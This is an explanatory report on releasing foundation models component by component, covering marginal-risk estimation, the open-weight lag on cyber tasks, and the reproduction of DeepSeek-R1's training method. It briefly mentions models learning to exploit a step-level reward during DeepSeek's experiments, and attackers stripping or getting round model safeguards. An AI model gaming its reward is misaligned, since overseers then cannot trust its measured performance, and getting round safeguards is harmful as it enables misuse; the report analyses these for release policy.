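# Releasing a Foundation Model in Parts: Separate Decisions on the Paper, Weights, Code and Training Data

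## The parts of a release and why they can be decided separately

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks, such as summarising text, writing computer code or generating images. When training ends, its developer has the model, the programs that built it, the training data and knowledge about what worked. A release makes some of this available to people outside the organisation, and developers have long disagreed about how much to release. In the spring of 2022, Google and DeepMind released only papers about their largest models, PaLM and Gopher. OpenAI let the public send requests to its models but kept the models on its own machines. Meta, EleutherAI (a research collective) and BigScience (a project led by the company Hugging Face) favoured broadly open release. In May of that year, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues described these policies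 in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* and proposed a way to break the release decision into smaller ones.

### How developers build a model, and what they can publish

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. They first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, filter out harmful content, delete duplicates and put the rest into a form the model can learn from. In pre-training, they feed these examples through a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight, and when the network makes a mistake the training algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the result. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for its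 intended use, partly through fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower datasets. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model on a new input is called inference.

Here, a paper means any public written account of the model, including technical reports, system cards (a developer's account of a model's tests and risks) and blog posts as well as scientific articles. Papers vary widely in depth. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the equations of the model's new architecture, the size of its training corpus and the sequence of its training steps. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI used to introduce its most capable open-weight model in October 2026, gives benchmark scores, demonstrations and a short account of the training.

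The weights are the model itself, and anyone who has the file can run it, inspect it and fine-tune it without permission. The file is ordinary apart from its size. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which need 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release*.

Inference code runs a finished model, using the weights and an input to compute the output. Training code builds a model and, broadly defined, includes the programs that clean the data and the exact settings of each run, which researchers call the recipe. Developers normally release inference code with the weights, since nobody can use the weights without it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer supplies the weights, a full description of the architecture,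 the tokenizer (a program that cuts text into tokens, the small pieces a model reads) and enough code to run the model on any input. Moonshot AI's download page for its model, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has a few lines of code that load the model with standard software libraries. Publishing the code that trained the model is a separate decision.

Training data is the text, images or audio from which the model learned. Readers easily confuse it with a description of the data, which belongs to the paper. Islam and Zaman (2026) point out in *What Carries Forward?* that naming Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, does not reveal which pages a developer used or how they were processed.

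Some combinations have their own names. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its code and data are public. A fully open model has public weights, training code and training data. With application programming interface (API) access, the provider keeps all the files. Users send inputs to the provider's machines and get outputs back, so the provider can monitor what they do and cut them off.

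### Four questions in place of one

Sastry found "release or don't release" too crude before Liang and colleagues did. *Beyond "Release" vs. "Not Release"* (2021) described "a vast and underexplored design space" and sketched parts of it. An API could return text or embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents a text. Approved auditors could have full access to a model's internals while ordinary users did not. Researchers could send in analyses for the developer to run, much as some already do with confidential health records.

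Liang and colleagues gave this space coordinates, in the form of four questions: what to release, to whom, when and how.

They divide what can be released into direct and indirect parts. Direct parts let people use an existing model, with varying levels of access. At the most limited level, the developer runs an experiment on a researcher's behalf. This allows close oversight, but the human becomes a bottleneck, making research that needs quick back-and-forth impossible. An API removes that bottleneck while still letting the developer monitor use and revoke access. The weights support work that an API does not, such as inventing new fine-tuning methods. Between these two options, the developer can host the weights in an environment it controls, so that researchers can work on them under supervision.

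An indirect part helps someone understand how a model was made, or build another. Liang and colleagues' list of indirect parts consists of the paper, the code for training and data processing, the training data, and computing power, which a developer can donate as cloud credits. Inference code is on neither their direct nor their indirect list, but it belongs with the direct parts because it only runs an existing model.

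This division matters for risk because direct and indirect parts are useful to different people. Anyone with the right hardware can run the weights, while a training recipe is useful only to those who can afford a training run. Liang and colleagues concede that the division is not perfectly sharp, since a sufficiently detailed paper could be equivalent to the model itself for a well-funded group bent on misuse. They judged that papers in practice leave out too much for full reproduction.

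"To whom" concerns how widely to give access, from trusted colleagues to approved applicants to the general public. Widening access brings in more diverse views but reduces trust. "When" depends partly on the model, for instance on its results in safety tests, and partly on outside conditions, such as which comparable models already exist. Liang and colleagues favoured staged release, in which each step gives out more or admits more people, and they wanted each step to depend on a stated condition. "How" covers what happens after release. They thought a developer should maintain a release the way programmers maintain software, with a public channel for reporting failures and a notice to users whenever the model changes or is retired.

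The four questions involve a conflict that Liang and colleagues did not claim to resolve. Because people can adapt a foundation model to so many uses, no single organisation can foresee all its risks, and outsiders from many institutions, cultures and disciplines need to examine it. Broad release makes that easier, but it also lets people use the model without the necessary safeguards, through malice or carelessness. Safety is therefore a reason both to restrict release, which gives more control over immediate harm, and to release openly, which gives a better understanding of harm in the long run. In 2022, Liang and colleagues worried less that any particular developer had struck the wrong balance than that each was deciding alone, and they proposed a review board to develop shared norms.

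Liang and colleagues used "release" to mean access for researchers, and expressly excluded product launches and trials with users. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish releasing a model from deploying a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A developer that offers a model through an API can keep research access separate from deployment by admitting only researchers, but it loses that control once the weights can be downloaded. Liang and colleagues noted that someone with direct access could deploy a model even where the terms of use forbid it, so anyone who publishes weights "for research" also has to consider products and misuse.

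### What a single scale leaves out

The best-known alternative is a ladder. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged releases on six levels:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer, or even outside one of its teams, can reach any part. DeepMind's Gopher is an example.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer releases the system in steps over time, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.
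3. Hosted: people use the model through an interface such as a website, as with the image generator Midjourney.
4. Cloud-based or API access: outside programs can query the model and sometimes fine-tune it, as with GPT-3.
5. Downloadable: people can take the model away, but the developer withholds other parts, such as the training data.
6. Fully open: every part is available, as with BigScience's language model BLOOM.

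Moving up the gradient makes audits and outside research easier and misuse harder to control. That is a fair first approximation, but Solaiman acknowledged that the gradient misses much of the detail about components. It also combines what is released, to whom and when on a single axis. "Staged" describes a schedule, while "downloadable" describes a kind of access, and a single model can have both. GPT-2 began on the second level and later belonged on the fifth. Solaiman also treats gating, the selection of who gets access, as a further choice that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access.

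If a developer can either publish or withhold each of five parts (paper, weights, inference code, training code and training data), there are 2⁵ = 32 possible releases, not counting choices about audience or timing. Some make little sense, such as inference code with no weights to run, but others are sensible and have no natural place on a ladder from closed to open. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a research project on model architectures, published weights for 16 models that use the Transformer, the standard design for language models. For 48 training runs with a different, "linear" design, it published the recipes and evaluation results but no weights, because only the Transformer weights had clearance for release. Anyone who wants the linear models has to train them again. This is the reverse of the usual open-weight release, which includes the model but not the means of building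 it, and both patterns occur within this one project.

Labels suffer from the same compression. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) files DeepSeek-R1 under "open weights models" but puts GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model that also has public weights, under "partially open models". *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that the word "open" often overstates how transparent a release is, and that developers should say precisely which components they share. (The formal definitions of open source AI, which bear on licensing, are a separate dispute.)

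Open-weight releases that would stand in about the same place on Solaiman's ladder can differ widely in what their developers disclose. Islam and Zaman checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 pre-training requirements from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers' disclosures. The 27 open-weight releases scored from 1 to 10. Developers gave the size of the training corpus for 23 of the 27, but adequately explained how they had acquired it for only five. None of the 27 met the requirements for access to training code or for data that outsiders could replicate.

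All 14 releases in the fully open group met both of those requirements, with scores between 14 and 18. Islam and Zaman used the availability of code and data to sort the models, so the gap between the groups is weaker evidence than it looks. The sorting does not explain the differences within each group. None of the 14 met the requirement to report which languages made up the data, and only three met the one for subject areas. An AI model did the first round of scoring and Islam and Zaman then checked every entry, so the scores do not come from two independent readings.

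Publishing a model's weights also doesn't ensure that people can run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision cost at least $300,000, not including servers. A university group without that money may get more use from a closed model's API than from weights it can legally download. The cost also hinders poorly funded criminals, though renting machines reduces it for both groups.

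### Which parts recent models came with

The table below covers six models. Four have published weights and differ mainly in what came with them. A fifth, Olmicro, also has published snapshots of its weights from during training. Three of the sources are new here. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) is the chip company NVIDIA's report on a model with 550 billion weights. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents a Swiss model. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) announced a family of five small research models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, is the oldest of the six and represents models available only through an API. "None announced" means that the developer did not mention releasing that part. It does not mean that the developer refused to release it.

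| Model | Paper | Weights | Training code | Training data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Public documentation | No; API access | None announced | None announced | Solaiman and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | Technical report | Yes | None announced | None announced | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | Blog post | Yes, under its own licence | None announced | None announced | Moonshot AI |
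| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | Technical report | Yes | Training recipes | Named datasets | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |
| Apertus 1.5 (Swiss AI) | Technical report | Yes, once the user accepts a use policy | Yes | Yes, every dataset | *Apertus 1.5* |
| Olmicro (Ai2) | Technical report | Yes, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints | Yes | Yes | Ai2 |

Several of the "yes" and "no" entries in this table are simplifications. NVIDIA promises "the training data" in its abstract, and the report lists particular collections, including 173 billion tokens of new code. The model was trained on 20 trillion tokens, and a list of new datasets does not establish that the whole corpus is public. *Apertus 1.5* goes further and identifies the version of each dataset that the model's developers used. Ai2's checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during training, mostly every 1,000 steps. Researchers can use them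 to find when a skill appeared or to restart training partway through, which they cannot do with the final weights alone.

The table also doesn't show that parts of a release can come out at different times. Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to users through its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November; TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported them public on 5 November. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, presented its model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company explained that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and that Z.ai wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. The weights came out on 28 August, after the date Z.ai had announced and two weeks after the model was presented, for a reason that concerned only the weights.

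Developers also do not settle these questions once for a whole family of models. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of neighbouring releases and found that the disclosure score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed level in seven. The first Llama report named its data sources and gave the share of each. The report on Llama 3.1 explained the data processing in more detail than its predecessor had, but did not break the data down by source. Between OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two fully open models, the total stayed the same because three disclosures were gained and three were lost. A disclosure counts as lost when the later documents no longer meet a requirement, though the older documents may well still be online. Unless the developer has said that the old details still apply, a researcher can only guess whether they describe the newer model.

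## Estimating what a release adds to science and to risk

The value and risk of publishing a part of a model both depend on what people already have. Weights add little danger if they only let a criminal do what a search engine already allows, and withholding a dataset does science no harm if nobody would use it. For each part, a developer needs to estimate who could do something with it that they cannot do now, what it would cost them, and how soon other models or tools would make the same thing possible.

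In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) worked out this comparison for the misuse of models with public weights. They use "marginal risk" to mean the risk that such a model adds beyond closed models, whose weights stay with the developer, and older technology such as web search.

### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

The steps cover one kind of misuse at a time. Kapoor and colleagues wrote them for weights, but they work for any part.

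1. Threat: name the misuse, how someone would carry it out and who that would be. A lone hacker and a state have different methods and resources.
2. Existing risk: estimate how much of this harm happens without the release. Criminals already send fraudulent emails, for example.
3. Existing defences: list what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Evidence of marginal risk: look for evidence of what the release adds, given those risks and defences. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds nothing, and a spam filter can catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it.
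5. Ease of defence: estimate how far defenders could adapt, perhaps with tools built on the same model.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions: write down what the estimate depends on, such as how fast models will improve or how cheap they will be to run.

The fourth step also depends on what the developer would do instead of publishing. If the alternative is an API, the right comparison is with that API, including the ways users get around its safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe.

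Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Such images existed long before open image models, and a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them. But open models let people fine-tune a version to depict one particular person, which others with no skill could then use on a laptop, and defences looked weak. They judged the marginal risk low for software that searches automatically for security flaws, because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use them too, and there was no known case of criminals succeeding with an open model.

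The second answer rested on their stated assumption that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. That assumption was reasonable in February 2024 but needed checking again by 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023. Its July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, counts two closed models released that April among the largest jumps AISI had seen. A developer can reuse the six steps but needs to work out the answer again from current evidence.

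### The same comparison for science

Kapoor and colleagues discuss the benefits of open weights separately and do not apply the six steps to them. A developer can still make the same comparison for benefits by naming the research, checking what existing models allow, and looking for evidence that the new part would allow more.

Weights let researchers study a model's internal workings. They also let others repeat an experiment years later, even after the company has retired the model from its API. Some studies need a model without safety filters, for example to simulate how people behave online, including how they insult each other. But much of this research can use any reasonably capable open-weight model. If several already exist, releasing another adds less, unless it can do something the others cannot.

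Training data is much scarcer than weights. Researchers need it to compare a model's biases with those in its data, which shows whether the model amplifies them, and to check whether a high test score is genuine or the model was trained on the test questions. The open-weight releases that Islam and Zaman checked all lacked training data, so the data behind a mediocre model might well add more to this research than the weights of a better one.

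The parts also differ in how long researchers would go without them or a substitute. If a comparable model will appear in three months, withholding the weights delays most researchers by about three months. Only the developer can supply the record of how this particular model was trained, so researchers go without it for as long as the developer keeps it private.

### Available and usable

Hardware costs can keep a university group from running weights it has downloaded, and there are other obstacles to using a published part. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between a part being available and being accessible, and divide access into three aspects. Resourcing is the hardware and money a user needs. Technical usability is the software and skill needed to use the part. Utility is whether the part suits the user's purpose, for instance whether the model works in the user's language.

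Their figures show how much the resources needed to run a single model can vary. Storing each weight of Llama 3.1 405B in one byte instead of two cuts the price of the necessary chips by about a third, to $200,000. The chips for DeepSeek v3 cost at least $256,000, yet a small model trained on the outputs of the related model DeepSeek-R1 runs on a personal computer. Available code can also be useless if it depends on libraries that exist only inside the developer's organisation.

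Misuse can cost far less for someone who rents. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that one attempt at a simulated cyberattack, using 100 million tokens, cost about $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The closed comparison models cost about $85.

Skill is a weaker barrier than it looks as well. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the non-profit-minded enterprise Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, sort potential users into four groups:

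- ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tricks for getting round safeguards
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on one machine
- professional teams, who can retrain it more thoroughly
- well-resourced organisations, with skills and computing power comparable to the original developer's

If one professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, ordinary users can download it. But Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the very largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and modifying those models still takes substantial computing power and expertise.

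That barrier falls with time. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best available models within a year (*Open-weight models*). A developer should make a separate estimate for each group of users, because a state might be able to use new weights the day they are released, while someone with one gaming computer has to wait for a smaller model.

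### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The lag between open-weight and closed models gives a first estimate of how long the difference made by a release lasts. For its July estimate, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular cyber skill. The tasks ranged in difficulty from those suited to a technically trained person with little security experience to those suited to a security expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

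AISI also tested models on simulated computer networks. One simulates a company network of about 20 machines, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. Together, the two kinds of test gave a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The seven-month figure is based on less evidence because AISI had few networks to test on. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

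The lag between closed and open-weight models had "broadly held" by December, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June on three new, better-protected networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Risk can therefore grow even if the lag stays the same, because the models that people can download after those few months are more dangerous each time.

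Others have measured the lag differently. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. Lyptus Research compared models by how long their tasks would take a human, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which is similar to one from Epoch AI.

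| Source | Ability measured | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Cyber | 2026 | About 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General | November 2026 | 64 days, for Kimi K3.1 Pro |

For a model with public weights, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first had an equal or better score to when the weights became public. The count for Kimi K3.1 Pro rose from 64 days to 93 by 3 December only because 29 more days had passed. The same method gives 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 at its release and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, so the 64-day figure describes one unusually strong model.

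The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because public test questions end up in training data. Results vary even within cybersecurity. In a joint British and American government test, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting known flaws in the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A developer should use the lag for the ability that makes its own model risky, not a general average.

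A developer needs to know how long it will be until somebody else publishes comparable weights, and none of these figures measures that exactly. The open-weight lag is a fair guess for a company with a leading closed model. For a company that already leads in open weights, the relevant comparison is with the next-best downloadable model. Raschka puts the leading Chinese and American open-weight models about three months apart.

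### An invented example: what three months buys

Suppose a developer has a model that can break into the control software of a certain water pump. There are 12,000 of these pumps, and engineers can repair 2,000 a month. They already have access to a closed model that finds the flaw. No downloadable model can do so yet, but the developer expects a competitor to publish one in three months. (The pumps and all the figures are invented.)

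If the developer publishes today, attackers can start at once, while the repairs take six months. On average 6,000 pumps are vulnerable over those months, which makes 6 × 6,000 = 36,000 pump-months of exposure. If the developer waits and the engineers start work today, only 6,000 pumps are left to repair when the competitor publishes. Repairing those takes three more months, with 3,000 vulnerable on average, which makes 9,000 pump-months, a quarter of the exposure from publishing today.

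In general, with N pumps, r repairs a month and a wait of L months, the exposure is (N − rL)² ÷ 2r, as long as some pumps remain unrepaired when the wait ends. The answer changes with the wait, and changes completely if the engineers do nothing until the weights are public:

| Months until a competitor publishes | Exposure if repairs start today | Exposure if repairs start when weights are public |
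|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36,000 pump-months | 36,000 pump-months |
| 1 | 25,000 | 36,000 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| 6 | 0 | 36,000 |

In the right-hand column, waiting only postpones the harm, and researchers can't use the weights in the meantime. In the left-hand column, the developer has to decide whether 27,000 fewer pump-months are worth three months of delayed research, and can't settle that by arithmetic. The calculation leaves out attackers who get past the closed model's safeguards, and small operators who could make repairs faster if they could run the published model. Including either would strengthen the case for publishing.

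Real defenders fall somewhere between the two columns. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, Lambert (2026) thought in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that more people and money were going into fixes, and took reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system was working. But a fix protects people only once they have installed it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, turning published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

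### Objections to the method

Few people who assess risk make the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Two years later, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. The lack of comparisons makes the method hard to apply, but it isn't a reason to reject the method or evidence that the risk is low. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study may still be right, but that it isn't sufficient evidence of added risk on its own.

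A developer could test for the difference directly by giving the same task to people with ordinary tools, people with the best model already downloadable, and people with the new model, after removing its safeguards as an attacker would. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that made a simpler comparison, between language models and the internet, and found no significant increase in access to the information needed for a biological attack. Estimates of the lag are only a partial substitute for such tests because they compare models without measuring what people achieve with them.

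The method also misses threats that nobody has thought of, because it starts by naming a threat. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their framework cannot weigh risks against benefits or account for what is lost by not releasing. Tse and colleagues' answer is to add a safety margin. They would set the threshold for dangerous ability lower for published weights than for a model behind an API, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

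A more serious problem is that small increases in risk accumulate. Tse and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report*, point out that releases that each add an acceptable amount of risk can together add a great deal. If each of ten releases raised some risk by 5% over the one before, the total increase would be 63%, yet each developer could truthfully say that its model was only slightly riskier than what was already available. Rules that set the acceptable level of risk by comparison with other models have the same weakness.

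One reply is that restraint by a single developer would achieve nothing, and *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) argued along these lines about keeping models with strong hacking skills from the public. This is true if an equivalent model is already downloadable. If an equivalent is still several months away, restraint helps because defenders can use those months.

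Tse and colleagues propose that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the threshold for release. A developer could do this by comparing its model with the best one available today, which shows what its own release adds, and with what was available on a fixed date, say two years earlier, which shows how far all the releases together have moved the baseline. The second comparison is necessary because they recommend lighter checks for models "well below the frontier", and a model that fits that description today may be more capable than any that existed when the developer last set its threshold.

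## Deciding what to put in the paper

Publishing a paper is a release even if nothing else comes with it, as was the case with Google's PaLM. Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview but did not make the model generally available.

A paper can advance science and add to risk, and how much it does of each depends on what it contains. A developer can decide separately whether to include, cut or delay each part.

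| Content | What it gives science | What it gives a rival or misuser |
|---|---|---|
| Results | A claim that others can test | Proof that a goal is within reach |
| Architecture | A way to explain and compare models | A design to copy, for those who can afford training |
| Training method | The means to reproduce and correct the work | Months of saved research |
| Data description | Grounds for judging bias and inflated test scores | Hints about which sources and mixtures work |
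| Compute used | Better estimates of cost and energy use | A budget for a copy |
| Safety evaluations | Warning of what to prepare for, and claims to check | Possibly a guide to dangerous skills or weak safeguards |
| Failures | Fewer repeated mistakes | The same saving |

The safety evaluations are the only part of the paper that would help a lone criminal much, because anyone with access to the model can try a published method of bypassing its safeguards.

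### Could a paper be equivalent to the model?

Liang and colleagues credit Connor Leahy of EleutherAI with arguing in 2021 that a detailed enough paper could be as good as the model itself to a well-funded group. If so, keeping the weights private withholds the model only from people who can't afford to reproduce it.

In reply, Liang and colleagues cited a logbook from one of Meta's training runs as an example of what real papers omit. They thought outsiders would also need the code, data and computing power.

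Both sides could be right about the same paper, depending on how long a capable group needs to work out the missing details. DeepSeek-R1 is a well-documented test of this.

### What DeepSeek published in January 2025

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek released its weights together with a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The main finding was that a model could learn this kind of reasoning without worked examples to copy, through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and gets a reward for success. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, from its V3 base model on problems with checkable answers. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

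DeepSeek explained the algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in enough detail for others to program it. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and a simple program gives each one a reward, for instance 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

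Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four answers out of 16 are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A limit called ε stops any single update from changing the model too much. DeepSeek gave the formula for this limit but not the value it used.

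The paper also described the four stages that produced R1 itself: fine-tuning on a few thousand readable solutions, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, and more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition.

DeepSeek also described two failures. It had tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, but steps were hard to define and check, and models learned to exploit the reward. It had also tried a search method inspired by the Go program AlphaGo, which struggled because text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves. DeepSeek added that others might still make these approaches work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) later drew on these failures in a case study of how research ideas develop.

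The January paper left out the reinforcement-learning questions, the training code, many of the settings, the computing power used and any results of safety tests.

### Who reproduced the method, and how well

Reproductions of DeepSeek-R1 came quickly. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, May 2025) lists 15 projects that used similar reinforcement learning, from universities and companies such as ByteDance, StepFun and Xiaomi. None used a model with more than 32 billion weights, while R1 has 671 billion. Some of the models were far smaller. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes TinyZero, a low-cost attempt from UC Berkeley, and a model with 7 billion weights that scored 43.3% on AIME 2024.

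The most informative attempt is *DAPO*, which researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong published on 17 March 2025, about two months after R1. DeepSeek had tried its reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight Alibaba model, and scored 47. The DAPO team trained the same model with plain GRPO and scored 30. They suspected that DeepSeek's paper had omitted critical details.

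They then worked out replacements. Under the advantage formula, if all 16 answers to a question are correct, or all are wrong, none differs from the mean and the model learns nothing. Replacing such questions with more useful ones raised the score from 42 to 50. The usual ε of 0.2 lets an update raise a token's probability by only a fifth, so a rare token goes from 1% to 1.2% at most, and the model stops exploring unusual ideas. The team raised the upper limit to 0.28. Further changes dealt with very long answers. The finished system beat DeepSeek's score of 47 with half as many training steps, and the team published its code and 17,000 training questions.

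The initial 17-point gap only roughly measures the effect of what DeepSeek's paper omitted, because the DAPO team also used different questions. Matching an experiment on a smaller model is also not the same as building R1. Still, the omissions delayed a capable company by only about two months.

Many groups took a shortcut and fine-tuned a smaller model on solutions that R1 wrote, which is a form of distillation. This required R1 but not the recipe. The table gives results for models with 32 billion weights, taken from DeepSeek's paper, *DAPO* and the survey by Zhang and colleagues.

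| Project | Method | Training examples | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's experiment | Reinforcement learning | Not given in January | 47 |
| DAPO | Reinforcement learning | 17,000 | 50 |
| s1K-1.1 | Distillation | 1,000 | 56.7 |
| OpenThoughts | Distillation | 114,000 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | Distillation | 800,000 | 72.6 |
| AM | Distillation | 1.4 million | 72.7 |
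| Light-R1 | Distillation | About 79,000 | 73.0 |

Three of the distillation projects (s1K-1.1, OpenThoughts and Light-R1) began with a stronger version of Qwen2.5-32B, which raises their scores. DeepSeek's own two results don't have that problem, and they still differ widely, at 47 with reinforcement learning and 72.6 with distillation. Four of the 15 reinforcement-learning projects also began with models already trained on R1's outputs. Much of what spread so fast after January 2025 therefore came from the weights, and the case is weaker evidence for Leahy's argument than the number of reproductions suggests.

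### What the Nature version added

A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* on 17 September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek responded to the referees by clarifying technical details, including the kinds of data it had used and the model's safety. It also gave the cost for the first time. Training took about 198 hours on 512 chips for R1-Zero and another 80 hours or so for R1. Including the creation of fine-tuning data, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The base model had cost about another $6 million.

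The longer version of *DeepSeek-R1* also breaks down the training questions by subject, including 26,000 in mathematics and 22,000 in science, and lists the settings of the experiment on Qwen2.5-32B. One of these settings solves a problem with GRPO, which penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy. The penalty becomes a hindrance over thousands of steps, so DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 steps. The DAPO team had only the January paper to work from and solved the problem on its own by removing the penalty altogether.

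By September such details were of little use to rivals, who had a working alternative from March onwards, but were more useful to people who wanted to check the work. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed the paper, said that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", so that others could verify and improve the algorithms.

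DeepSeek still did not publish the training data, which left a dispute open. Researchers at OpenAI reportedly thought that R1 had learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from those models, though its base model would have picked up some AI-generated text from the web. The published method partly made up for the missing data, because other laboratories could reproduce it. Another referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, couldn't be completely sure but thought these reproductions showed that the recipe probably worked without OpenAI's outputs.

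Peer review did not resolve every concern about the R1 paper. (*Nature* had also published the AlphaFold 3 paper without its code in 2024.) *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* objects to the R1 paper's limited safety evaluations and calls for mandatory data documentation and independent audits. Reproducing the training method can't replace a missing safety test, because it produces a different model.

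### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

A rival that copies a method is mainly a commercial problem. A paper also makes misuse worse if attackers gain more from it than defenders do. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out what determines which side gains more.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where they can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. Who is in the zone depends on which part is released. A new insight helps experts who had almost reached it themselves, code helps people with less skill, and weights help those who can't pay for training. For R1's training method, the zone included ByteDance and university groups with some chips,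 but not someone writing fraudulent emails.

How much publication helps defenders depends on whether a fix exists and how easily it spreads. Publishing a software flaw often helps them because the maker can write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse often resembles the lock case. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Software that detects fake voices would have to monitor calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it.

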